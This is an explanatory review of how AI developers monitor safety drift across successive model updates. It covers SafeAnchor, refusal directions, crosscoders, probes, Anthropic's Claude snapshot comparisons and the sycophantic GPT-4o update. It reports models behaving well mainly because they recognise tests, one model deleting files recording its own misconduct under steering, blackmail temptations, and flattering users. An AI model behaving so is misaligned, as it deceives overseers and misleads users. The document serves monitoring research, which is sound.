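Drift on general maths and code problems was a poor guide to what the model was forgetting. For each of the first six languages, Wu compared the checkpoint saved just after the model learned it with the final one, and measured how much worse the model had become at predicting correct answers. The average loss rose by 0.31 for the memory table, 0.30 for shared LoRA and 0.16 for merged LoRA. The model forgot about as much with the memory table as with shared LoRA, even though the memory table produced by far the least drift on maths and code.

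Drift on the learned languages' own inputs was a much better indicator of forgetting. Across the 18 combinations of language and method, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.85. This drift averaged 39 per cent for the memory table, 38 for shared LoRA and 30 for merged LoRA. Under shared LoRA, drift on Navajo inputs was near the high end, at 61 per cent, and the number of Navajo words the model inflected correctly fell from 23 of 64 to 8. In a separate experiment with Llama-3-8B, to which Wu added an empty memory table, the correlation was 0.71.

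Some relation between drift and forgetting is unavoidable here, because with a fixed output head the predictions can change only if the activations do. The 18 combinations also come from only six languages, with one run per method. Because Wu correlated drift and forgetting over the same interval, the result shows which languages the model forgot most but not whether drift came first.

For safety monitoring, the fixed inputs should therefore include harmful requests, since drift on general text may be a poor guide to changes in refusals. The memory table provides a further reason. Wu presented the maths and programming problems as plain text, but trained the languages in chat format. Training on later languages rewrote the rows for the chat markers, which every conversation looks up. An assistant also reads those rows when it receives a harmful request, so its activations on such requests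 could drift much more than they did on plain-text maths. Wu ran no safety tests, so this remains a guess.

With the memory table, unlike with any adapter, every activation for a text stays exactly the same if training has changed none of the rows that the text looks up. Training on all seven languages changed 0.21 per cent of the rows, and a developer could list and restore those rows. Wu therefore recommends that a deployed model write new knowledge only into the table. However, a changed row is still 160 numbers. A developer who knows which phrases look it up knows where to test, but must still find out what the model now does differently. The experiment measured how much changed and at which layers, but did not identify any changed concept.

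### Safety scores over five domains

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked safety over a shorter chain of updates. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, and the chain was later extended to finance and science. Each domain had 5,000 ordinary training examples, none chosen to be harmful. The safety score averages the share of harmful requests refused, a truthfulness score, and a score for the absence of social bias.

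| Training method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary training reduced safety in every round. The order of the domains made little difference, since all six orderings of the first three produced final safety scores between 40.5 and 44.9. A Mistral model fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three domains. Mixing safety examples into the data, which a developer would probably try first, slowed the decline, but the model's score still fell to 50.9 after five domains.

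SafeAnchor tries to keep the training away from whatever the model's safe behaviour depends on. It first calculates the gradients for 500 safety examples, which show how changing each adapter weight would affect the probability of a good answer. About eight directions per layer account for 90 per cent of the variation in these gradients. If the columns of V are those directions and g is the gradient for the new domain, the method replaces g with

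g − V(Vᵀg)

so that learning about law, for example, moves the weights only at right angles to the safety directions. In layers that matter less for safety, it lets part of the removed component back in. It also penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the safety examples.

Damage can still build up indirectly, so the model is tested after each domain. It responds to 200 harmful requests, and Llama Guard judges whether it refused. If the refusal rate is below 95 per cent of the original rate, the model trains for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current domain's data, then repeats the test. If it fails again, it gets at most one more such repair. In five runs over three domains, the 15 checks triggered three repairs, and each brought the refusal rate back above the threshold.

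The check depends entirely on outputs, so an assistant would pass it even if it still refused the 200 requests only because they looked like a test.

A fall of 13 points after one round of ordinary LoRA is not a subtle change. The model that SafeAnchor protected is a better example of slow drift, as it lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points in each round and 9.8 in all. With 200 requests and a refusal rate near 90 per cent, the standard error is about 2 points, so one round's loss is roughly the size of the sampling error. Guo and colleagues sensibly compare each new rate with the original one, which lets small losses add up.

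Even so, the average safety score after the third domain was 85.2, below the threshold of 86.8 calculated from the starting score of 91.4. The paper doesn't explain this. Refusals may have stayed above the threshold while truthfulness or bias got worse, a decline that a test of refusals alone would miss.

### Whether safety directions last

A developer can track a safety direction over many updates only if the direction keeps its meaning. Guo and colleagues recalculated the safety directions after every domain and compared each new set with the previous one. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 after medicine, 0.89 after law and 0.87 after code. Between the first set and the last it was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random directions. Some of this similarity comes from the method, which forms each new set by merging the old directions with newly calculated ones. When they stopped updating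 the directions, the final safety score fell from 85.2 to 80.1, so the original directions were slowly going out of date.

The directions moved most in the programming round, when two of the three repairs happened. A useful internal monitor would show this kind of agreement, but three rounds are too few to establish it, and this measurement was not used to trigger repairs. The directions are also in the adapter's weights, so their stability doesn't guarantee that a refusal direction in the activations is equally stable.

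*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several refusal directions in the activations at different stages of training, then tested them again in the final checkpoints of Llama3-8B and two Gemma 2 models. Seven or eight directions per model were still significantly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. When the researchers added one direction at a time to the activations on harmless requests, four to six directions per model reduced the compliance rate below 80 per cent, but only two or three reduced it below 10 per cent.

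This supports reusing an old direction after later updates. However, although eight directions in Llama3-8B still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, only five could bring compliance below 80 per cent. A developer who only measured activity along an old direction could therefore get a normal reading from one with little control over refusals. The final checkpoints don't show whether the weaker directions had ever been stronger. The models were also trained with the paper's own alignment method, and updates that aim to preserve refusals may weaken refusal directions less than months of user feedback would.

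Kaplan also describes a finding by Galichin and colleagues (2026) that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features rather than creating new ones, which should help old directions remain useful. In another study Kaplan describes, Nghiem and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy, a change that a monitor tracking only refusal could miss.

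### What "earlier" means

The strongest practical argument for looking inside a model is that internal signs of a change might appear before the model's behavior changes. Several studies report early signs like this, but they don't all define them the same way.

Raju claims that Shesha, which compares how two versions rank pairs of texts by distance, gives earlier warning than CKA in 73 per cent of models. Raju took 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and added random noise at 51 levels of strength instead of training them. For each measure, Raju recorded the lowest noise level at which it showed a change of more than 5 per cent. That level was lower for Shesha than for CKA in 19 models and the same in the other seven.

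"Earlier" therefore refers to a lower noise level than CKA needed, not to time. The gap was also small, with average levels of 0.123 for Shesha and 0.136 for CKA. Procrustes distance passed 5 per cent at a much lower level, 0.040, but it also gave many more false alarms.

Raju's data do allow a rough comparison with behaviour:

| Noise level | Fall in accuracy | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
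| 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.15 | 1.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 32.9% | 27.1% | 39.4% |

An alarm with a 5 per cent threshold on Shesha would have gone off when accuracy had fallen by about 0.4 per cent. This might be useful, but most of the apparent lead comes from applying the same threshold to quantities on different scales. Accuracy had already begun to fall, and a large enough test would have detected the drop. Across all noise levels, the three measures followed the loss of accuracy about equally closely, with rank correlations of 0.93 or 0.94.

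Random noise is also a poor imitation of harmful training, because it damages everything a little instead of pushing the model in a particular direction. This matters because a general measure can be nearly useless for predicting a specific property, much as drift on maths was for predicting whether Wu's model would forget Navajo. In Raju's results, a version of Shesha that measures how consistent a single model's activations are had a correlation of only 0.10 with how well steering worked on real sentiment data, while a version that used the sentiment labels had a correlation of 0.96. Like Wu's drift measure, Shesha shows how much a model has changed but not what has changed.

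In OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature and in Kaplan's medical experiments, internal signs appeared at a lower share of bad training data than misaligned answers did. Kaplan also cites CANARY (Parekh, 2026), which detects harmful training data from changes in a model's internal states. Parekh claims that harmful data leaves no visible trace in outputs when it makes up less than 7.5 per cent of the training data. These results suggest that internal measurements can be more sensitive than some output tests. But OpenAI's and Kaplan's experiments compared separate copies of a model, so they don't show that one model's internals would change before its answers do. If bad data arrived at a constant rate, a more sensitive test would probably detect the effect sooner, but confirming this would require testing an actual sequence of checkpoints.

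### The onset of misalignment during training

Researchers can check whether internal changes precede behavioral ones by saving checkpoints during one round of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is a good case to study this way because it can appear suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper that compares learning with chemical systems, describes experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025) with rank-1 LoRA adapters. Such an adapter can only add a multiple of a single direction to a matrix's output, so it is easy to track what it learns at each step. Across several model families and sizes, the directions for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the fine-tuned weights and the misalignment itself.

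Monitors that extrapolate from a steady trend handle abrupt changes poorly, but a warning sign may still appear before behaviour changes. According to the same theoretical paper, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the *gradient norm*, which they consider an early-warning signal. The gradient is a vector that describes how the training loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and its norm is the vector's magnitude. Training already calculates the gradient, so a developer could record its norm with almost no extra computation.

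This is the clearest case here of an internal sign that appears earlier in training than the behaviour, but it is also the least informative. A peak in the gradient norm shows that something is changing quickly, but not whether the model is learning to mislead people or to use a new programming language. A developer also can't recognise a peak until the norm has started to fall. In a product like Composer, where each round brings new data, the norm would presumably rise and fall for many harmless reasons.

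The delay may arise because the model's movement along a misaligned direction follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Its speed would then be greatest halfway along. If answers become visibly bad only when the model is, say, 90 per cent of the way, any measure of speed will peak before the behaviour changes. A measure of position, such as a projection onto a persona vector, would give less advance warning.

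Nghiem and colleagues found roughly this with their seven trait directions. Kaplan reports that their measure detected significant drift at about the point in training when the answers became measurably misaligned. It usually signalled the problem promptly, but not in advance. Unlike the gradient norm, it gave some idea of what had changed, because each direction has a name.

The choice of behavioural test can also create a lead. Suppose an answer counts as harmful only if ten successive choices of words all go the wrong way, and training steadily raises the chance of each from 50 to 90 per cent. The rate of harmful answers is then

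- 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent, at the start
- 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, halfway through
- 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, at the end.

A count of harmful answers would stay near zero for the first half and then rise sharply. An internal measurement that rose in line with the 50, 70 and 90 per cent would appear to give early warning, but so would the word probabilities, which are outputs. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argue that many new abilities of language models seem sudden because researchers use discontinuous measures like this count.

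A fair test of whether internal readings give earlier warning would compare them with the most sensitive output measures available, such as the probability of the first word of a refusal. Goodfire's amplification used only output scores and gave a warning about OLMo when 5 per cent of its training was complete. The studies of onset don't show that internal readings would have given an earlier warning. On present evidence, a model's internals can change before a simple count of its bad answers does, but it is much less clear that they change before its outputs change measurably.

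### From how much to what

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that researchers should explain changes by comparing successive checkpoints. A good method, they say, would run the same inputs through every version, use intermediate checkpoints to find when a change began, and include placebo controls, which serve the same purpose as control updates. In their proposed procedure, researchers train identical small classifiers to detect some property at every layer of every checkpoint. The results form a grid that shows the checkpoint and layer at which the property first became readable. Researchers then copy activations from a checkpoint before the change into one after it. If the difference in those activations caused the change in behaviour, the old behaviour should return.

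Their formal definition of a behavioural shift, however, would miss slow drift. A shift occurs when some measure of behaviour changes by more than a threshold between one checkpoint and the next. In their example, the threshold is 50 percentage points, and the share of urgent medical cases in which a model recommends immediate help goes from 80 to 90 and then to 20 per cent, so the final fall counts as a shift. If the model had gone from 90 to 20 per cent in fourteen updates of 5 points each, no update would have counted. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference checkpoint would solve this, and the rest of the procedure could stay the same.

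The researchers tried parts of the procedure on a single pair of models, a small Qwen model before and after training on bad medical advice, with 15 prompts. The two versions' activations differed most in the last three of the 24 layers. While the new model was writing, the researchers replaced its activations in the third-to-last layer with the original model's, and its answers became more like the original's. In a representative prompt, words such as "mild" and "headache" also had more influence on the new model's answer than on the original's. These results partly explain what changed, but they can't show when it changed, because there was no sequence of checkpoints.

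A feature dictionary could in principle answer both questions, but none of the studies of successive updates described here used one. For Wu's experiment, one could train a single crosscoder on the original model and the seven later checkpoints. Each feature would have eight directions, one per checkpoint, and their lengths would show whether the feature appeared suddenly after Navajo, grew a little with every language, or appeared and later disappeared. Because the checkpoints would share features, there would be no need to match separately trained dictionaries. The artefacts that make a shared feature look new could still occur, and eight versions would create more opportunities for them.

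For a commercial product, comparing the model with the reference every month would cost far less than comparing it after every update. A slowly growing feature would also be easier to find after a month of updates than after five hours.

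## Comparisons of real training runs and released models

Two research groups have trained dictionaries that each cover several checkpoints of a single model, which Wu's experiment lacked. They used them to study *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The changes they found had not been planted by anyone. Anthropic has since compared snapshots of its own models before release, and OpenAI once had to withdraw an update after its tests missed the update's main flaw.

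### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of small open models with 154 public checkpoints from each training run. They chose 32 of these checkpoints, 20 from the first 10,000 training steps and 12 from the remaining 133,000, and trained each crosscoder on all 32. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features, each with one direction per checkpoint.

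The researchers tested whether the length of a feature's direction reflects how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a single checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The classifiers made larger errors where the feature's direction was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length, so length seems to reflect a real property of the checkpoint.

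Some features already existed in the random starting weights and mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Simple features tended to form first. For example, features that respond to the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated phrase mostly appeared after step 10,000.

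Around step 1,000, most features' directions also rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their old ones, so a monitor that kept using the old directions would have measured almost nothing. After that, they rotated slowly, and the final directions still clearly resembled those from just after the sharp rotation. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse a safety direction, provided no later update causes another sharp rotation.

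### The same grammar from different features

Ge and colleagues also tested which features affect what the model writes. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Let m be the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The researchers compared each sentence with a version whose subject was singular and estimated the contribution of feature i as

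[f_i(plural) − f_i(singular)] × ∂m/∂f_i

If a feature's strength falls from 4 to 0 when "teachers" becomes "teacher", and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to m, the feature contributes 2 to m. The amount each unit adds can vary, so the researchers averaged it over several points between the two sentences.

They then removed the highest-ranked features, or kept only those features. On each of three tasks, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance at checkpoints throughout training. But the most important features changed over time. For example, three features that respond to phrases like "near the desk" each made the largest contribution at a different point in training. The model was doing the same task with different features, much as the assistant in the email example gives the same refusal for a different reason.

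Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, investigated this kind of change more directly. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion weights each. For every feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were zero. With E_ref and E_new as a feature's effects at two checkpoints, they calculated

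relative importance = |E_new| / (|E_ref| + |E_new|)

A value near 1 means that the feature matters only at the later checkpoint, and 0.5 means that it matters equally at both.

Pythia's accuracy on these tests rose from near chance to above 90 per cent in the first 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared many important features, but many others mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had most of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while one for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at 286 billion. BLOOM's performance also hardly changed between 55 and 341 billion tokens, but several languages came to share many more of their most important features.

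These are real cases in which a model's accuracy stayed the same while the way it computed its answers changed. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs may have shifted without affecting it. The model was also still training on billions of new tokens, so the changes were probably much larger than those from training on a few hours of users' conversations.

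Relative importance could help when two versions represent the same concepts equally strongly but use them differently, a difficulty that an ordinary crosscoder doesn't resolve. Suppose removing the harm feature lowers the score for "Sorry" over "Sure" by 3 in the old version of the email assistant and by 0.3 in the new one. The feature's directions in the two versions may have equal lengths, but its relative importance is 0.3/3.3, or 0.09. If the figures are reversed for the "this looks like a test" feature, its relative importance is 0.91. A developer could find both features by ranking features by relative importance, without suspecting either in advance.

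The formula ignores signs, so it can miss a feature whose effect has reversed. If a feature's effect on refusing is +2 in one version and −2 in the other, its relative importance is 0.5, the same as if nothing had changed. A developer should therefore check the signed effects too. The comparison also works only if the dictionary contains the relevant features.

As a check, Bayazit and colleagues removed each of the ten most important features in turn and measured the actual effect at both checkpoints. On Pythia, the ratio of these effects had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with relative importance, which is unsurprising because relative importance is an estimate of the same effects. The average correlation with the ratio of decoder lengths was 0.79, and in one comparison it was only 0.32, so the length of a feature's direction can be a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

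### The cost of following many versions

These studies show that one dictionary can track a model across dozens of versions. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone.

A crosscoder's memory and computation requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model itself, and covers only one layer. A crosscoder for all 1,750 checkpoints from a year like Composer's would be about 55 times larger than that. Twelve monthly checkpoints and a reference would be well below the number Ge and colleagues used, but the model would be much bigger.

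Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one A100 GPU to compare two checkpoints of a billion-weight model, and about 12 hours to compare three. They expect that making many comparisons will be difficult for models above 7 billion weights. Their crosscoders also lost a good deal of information about the most heavily trained checkpoints. When they replaced Pythia's final activations with the three-way crosscoder's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.54, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 42 per cent on a geometric average.

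Using fewer checkpoints saves money but misses any feature that appears and disappears between them. Late in training, Ge and colleagues' checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, or some 27 billion tokens. They counted a feature as present only when its direction was longer than 0.3, because their design leaves even inactive features with a small length. That threshold is reasonable for a history of pretraining, but a monitor for slow drift would also need to examine growth below it.

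Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where accuracy or average activations had visibly shifted. A developer looking for a subtle change would see no such shift and would probably have to choose checkpoints by date.

### What grew during Claude's training

Anthropic looked for safety problems in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the released model with a snapshot from early in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), a document about its testing and risks, the researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot, checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots, and ranked features by how much their average strength had risen.

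The ranking depended heavily on the prompts. On documents like those used in pretraining, very little changed. On random chat questions a lot changed, but mostly in features for the format of a conversation. The interesting results came from scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by letting it discover that it could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Several features related to fake or fictional material were among the ten that had risen most:

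| Feature | Synthetic temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
| Fictional content | – | 7th | – | – |

A dash means the feature was outside the top ten. For the synthetic temptations, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features were not merely responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

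The lists also contained features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in data files. Someone had to notice that four features belonged together and suggested awareness of being tested. That was easier because the model's outputs had changed in the same direction, with the model saying more often that a scenario looked like a test.

Some features had fallen instead. On the tempting scenarios, notable ones included a feature for mystical-sounding, often harmful AI characters and another for attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI. Anthropic took these declines as signs of real improvement. On questions about the model's opinions, the feature that fell most represented an AI reflecting on itself.

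The researchers also used Goodfire's method of amplifying the difference between two versions' token scores. Applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the newer model identify tests more often, and sometimes earlier in its answer. It also made the model blunter, probably because training had made it less inclined to flatter users. Anthropic took this as a hint that such training could make the model rude if it went too far.

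### What happened when researchers suppressed those features

A rise in features for fakery doesn't show that those features affect behaviour. To test whether they do, the researchers steered the model against directions that might represent awareness of being tested as it worked. They used the four features in the table, six others, and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that describes a scenario as fictional and one that describes it as real.

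Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80 per cent of 100 synthetic scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 1 to 5 per cent of cases and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that recorded its own misconduct, but it deleted them when one direction was suppressed.

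As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. This reduced remarks about tests by less, and the model never misbehaved. General damage from steering is therefore unlikely to explain the largest effects. The smallest effects are less certain, because 1 per cent of 100 scenarios is a single answer.

Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent of 50 scenarios on research sabotage, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on financial crimes. Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the synthetic temptations and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the new model behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

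Results from an earlier snapshot also supported both parts of that conclusion. Suppressing the recognition of tests increased misbehaviour more in that snapshot than in the released model, sometimes to above Claude Sonnet 4's rate. If later training had only made the model better at recognising tests, the two snapshots should have misbehaved at similar rates once that recognition was suppressed.

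This is the closest real case to the email example, in which a model's refusal comes to depend on the thought "this looks like a test". Repeating the temptation tests would have shown only a perfect score. Comparing snapshots suggested which features to suppress, and suppressing them showed that part of the score depended on the model recognising the test.

The evidence still has two limitations. First, some of the directions may mix awareness of tests with ethical caution, in which case suppressing those directions would suppress both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the features and prompts it used don't refer to good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. Second, an effect under strong steering doesn't show how much a feature matters in normal use. The researchers ran the earlier snapshot 1,000 times without steering. In the runs where it had not mentioned a test, the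 four features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

The snapshot comparison covered only the start and end of one stretch of training, so it can't show whether test awareness grew steadily or appeared in a single round. The same autoencoder could have measured test awareness at every saved snapshot in between.

### Later system cards

Anthropic has continued this work in its system cards. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box model diffing" and another on suppressing representations of test awareness. The second section covers automated audits and tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge, and estimates how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview analyses how post-training affected "transgressive actions", as part of a larger study of overly aggressive behaviour.

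Claude Sonnet 5, released later in 2026, remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models did. According to Anthropic, its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. If that trend continues, passing a behavioural test will become weaker evidence of what a model does elsewhere, and comparing internals will become more useful.

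Interpreting feature activations remains laborious. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about syntax or word choice, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. For the Opus 4.6 card, the researchers used contrasting prompts to narrow down the features. They have since tried averaging a model's activations over each whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. This leaves far fewer readings to interpret but can hide a brief, important one.

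A system card describes a comparison made once, before a release, by people who have weeks of the model's training history and a good idea of what to look for. Monitoring a continually trained model would require similar comparisons at regular intervals.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

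OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

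The update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of real users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

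Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' judgement and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

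Unlike slow drift, this change came from a single update, and people noticed it within days. But the pressure came from users' approval, as in the CodeBot example, and OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. If the same change had arrived in fifty small steps, users might have slightly preferred the newer version in each trial and might never have noticed a sudden difference.

### Whether model diffing would have caught it

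Some interpretability researchers have suggested that model diffing could have caught the problem before release. Nobody has published a test of this, and outsiders would have difficulty running one because they don't have the weights of either version.

There is some evidence that comparing a model's internals can track changes in sycophancy. Nghiem and colleagues included sycophancy among the traits they measured with activation directions. When Anthropic compared snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts about sycophancy, features for factual explanation had become more active, consistent with the model's less sycophantic answers. But Anthropic already had a test for sycophancy. If OpenAI had thought to run similar prompts, it could have read the answers without comparing the model's internals.

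In a fair test, researchers would therefore have to find the problem without being told what it was. OpenAI would need to give them the withdrawn version and the one before it, unlabeled, along with ordinary conversations not chosen to provoke flattery. The researchers would fix their method in advance and submit a short ranked list of the changes that concerned them. Because this update is now famous, the people interpreting the features would be tempted to look for sycophancy, so the test would be better if it also included less familiar updates.

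The test would also need controls. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and the researchers could apply the same method to the updates OpenAI considered harmless. Other researchers should get the same amount of time to compare the versions' outputs, using diffing agents or amplified token scores. If an agent could find the flattery in an hour by chatting with both versions, a success for internal methods would mean less.

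A further experiment could test how the changes combined. Suppose that three changes each move the model by 1.5 along a sycophancy direction, and that its answers become visibly sycophantic at 4. Each change alone would pass a behavioural test, but if their effects add up, the three together would move the model by 4.5. Internal measurements of each change could then predict the problem. The effects may not add up in real training, which OpenAI could check by training a separate copy of the model with each change and measuring all the copies along the same direction.

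Even a correct warning might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already overruled one from people who had used the model. A report that feature 18,204 had risen by 30 per cent would probably have been less persuasive, unless it included examples of the behaviour.

### Tracking commercial models from outside

Customers and outside researchers can usually see only a model's answers. In a well-known early study from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the answers of the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. This change could break a customer's software, but it didn't mean that GPT-4 had become that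 much worse at programming.

More recent comparisons of answers, such as Kirgis and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT-5 and Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini releases, have the same strengths and weaknesses. They don't require access to the weights, but outsiders have to collect answers before the model changes, because they can't ask the old version new questions if the provider withdraws it.

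Token probabilities, where a provider reveals them, are much more sensitive to small changes than counts of answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and an update raises the log probability of "yes" by 0.05, which brings the rate to 52.6 per cent. An outsider who counts answers would need about 6,000 from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the outsider could read the log probability directly, and differences between servers made the readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, then with 20 independent readings of each version the change would be about 3.2 times the standard error. Asking the same few questions every day would then be cheap enough for an ordinary customer.

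Such a test shows that something has changed, but gives very little information about what changed. The provider may have changed the weights, compressed them, edited the system prompt or added a filter. On the Sunday of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the model's answers by editing its instructions, before it replaced the weights. An outsider would have seen the answers change twice in two days, without being able to tell which change came from the instructions and which from the weights. This is less of a problem for developers, who know what they changed. A regulator or independent evaluator could still treat an unexplained shift as a good reason to ask the developer for the internal comparison.

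### Counting the changes that nobody found

When researchers plant changes in a model, they can calculate what fraction of them a method finds. They can't do this for a real model because they have no complete list of what changed. Anthropic found four related features and showed that some of them mattered, but nobody knows how many other important changes happened during the same months of training. The GPT-4o update may have had other flaws that annoyed users less and so drew no complaints.

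Comparing the results of two methods gives a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose an internal method finds 20 real differences between two versions, an output method finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The output method found half of the internal method's differences, so if the methods are independent, it should have found about half of all the differences. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two methods together found 25 and missed about 5.

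The methods are unlikely to be independent, though. Both find large and frequent changes most easily, so their lists will overlap more than chance would predict and the estimate will be too low. If 14 of the 15 had been on both lists, the estimated total would be about 21, the same as the number already found, even if both methods had missed many rare changes. Small, slow changes in how a model handles unusual requests are the most likely to be missing from both lists.

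## Keeping a monitoring scheme valid while the model changes

To keep comparing a model with its reference, a developer needs a measuring tool that still works on later versions. The tool may be a dictionary of features or a *linear probe*. A linear probe gives activations h a score, w·h + b, and the developer fits the direction w and offset b to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the score for harmful requests falls after fifty updates, the model may have become less sensitive to harm. But it may also represent harm as clearly as before along a slightly different direction, in which case the probe is out of date.

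### Whether old probes still work

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two small chat models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Duan measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Compressing the weights lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases, but fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for requests that a model should refuse were the least fragile.

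When Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations, the probes typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost accuracy, so most of the information was still in the model. A developer who relied on the old probes would have seen a drop in accuracy caused mostly by the probes themselves.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes from four base models had almost the same AUC on later models trained from those bases, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test. Yet the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Under one kind of training, 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts. A 30-degree turn in a harm direction is therefore weak evidence that the model treats harm differently.

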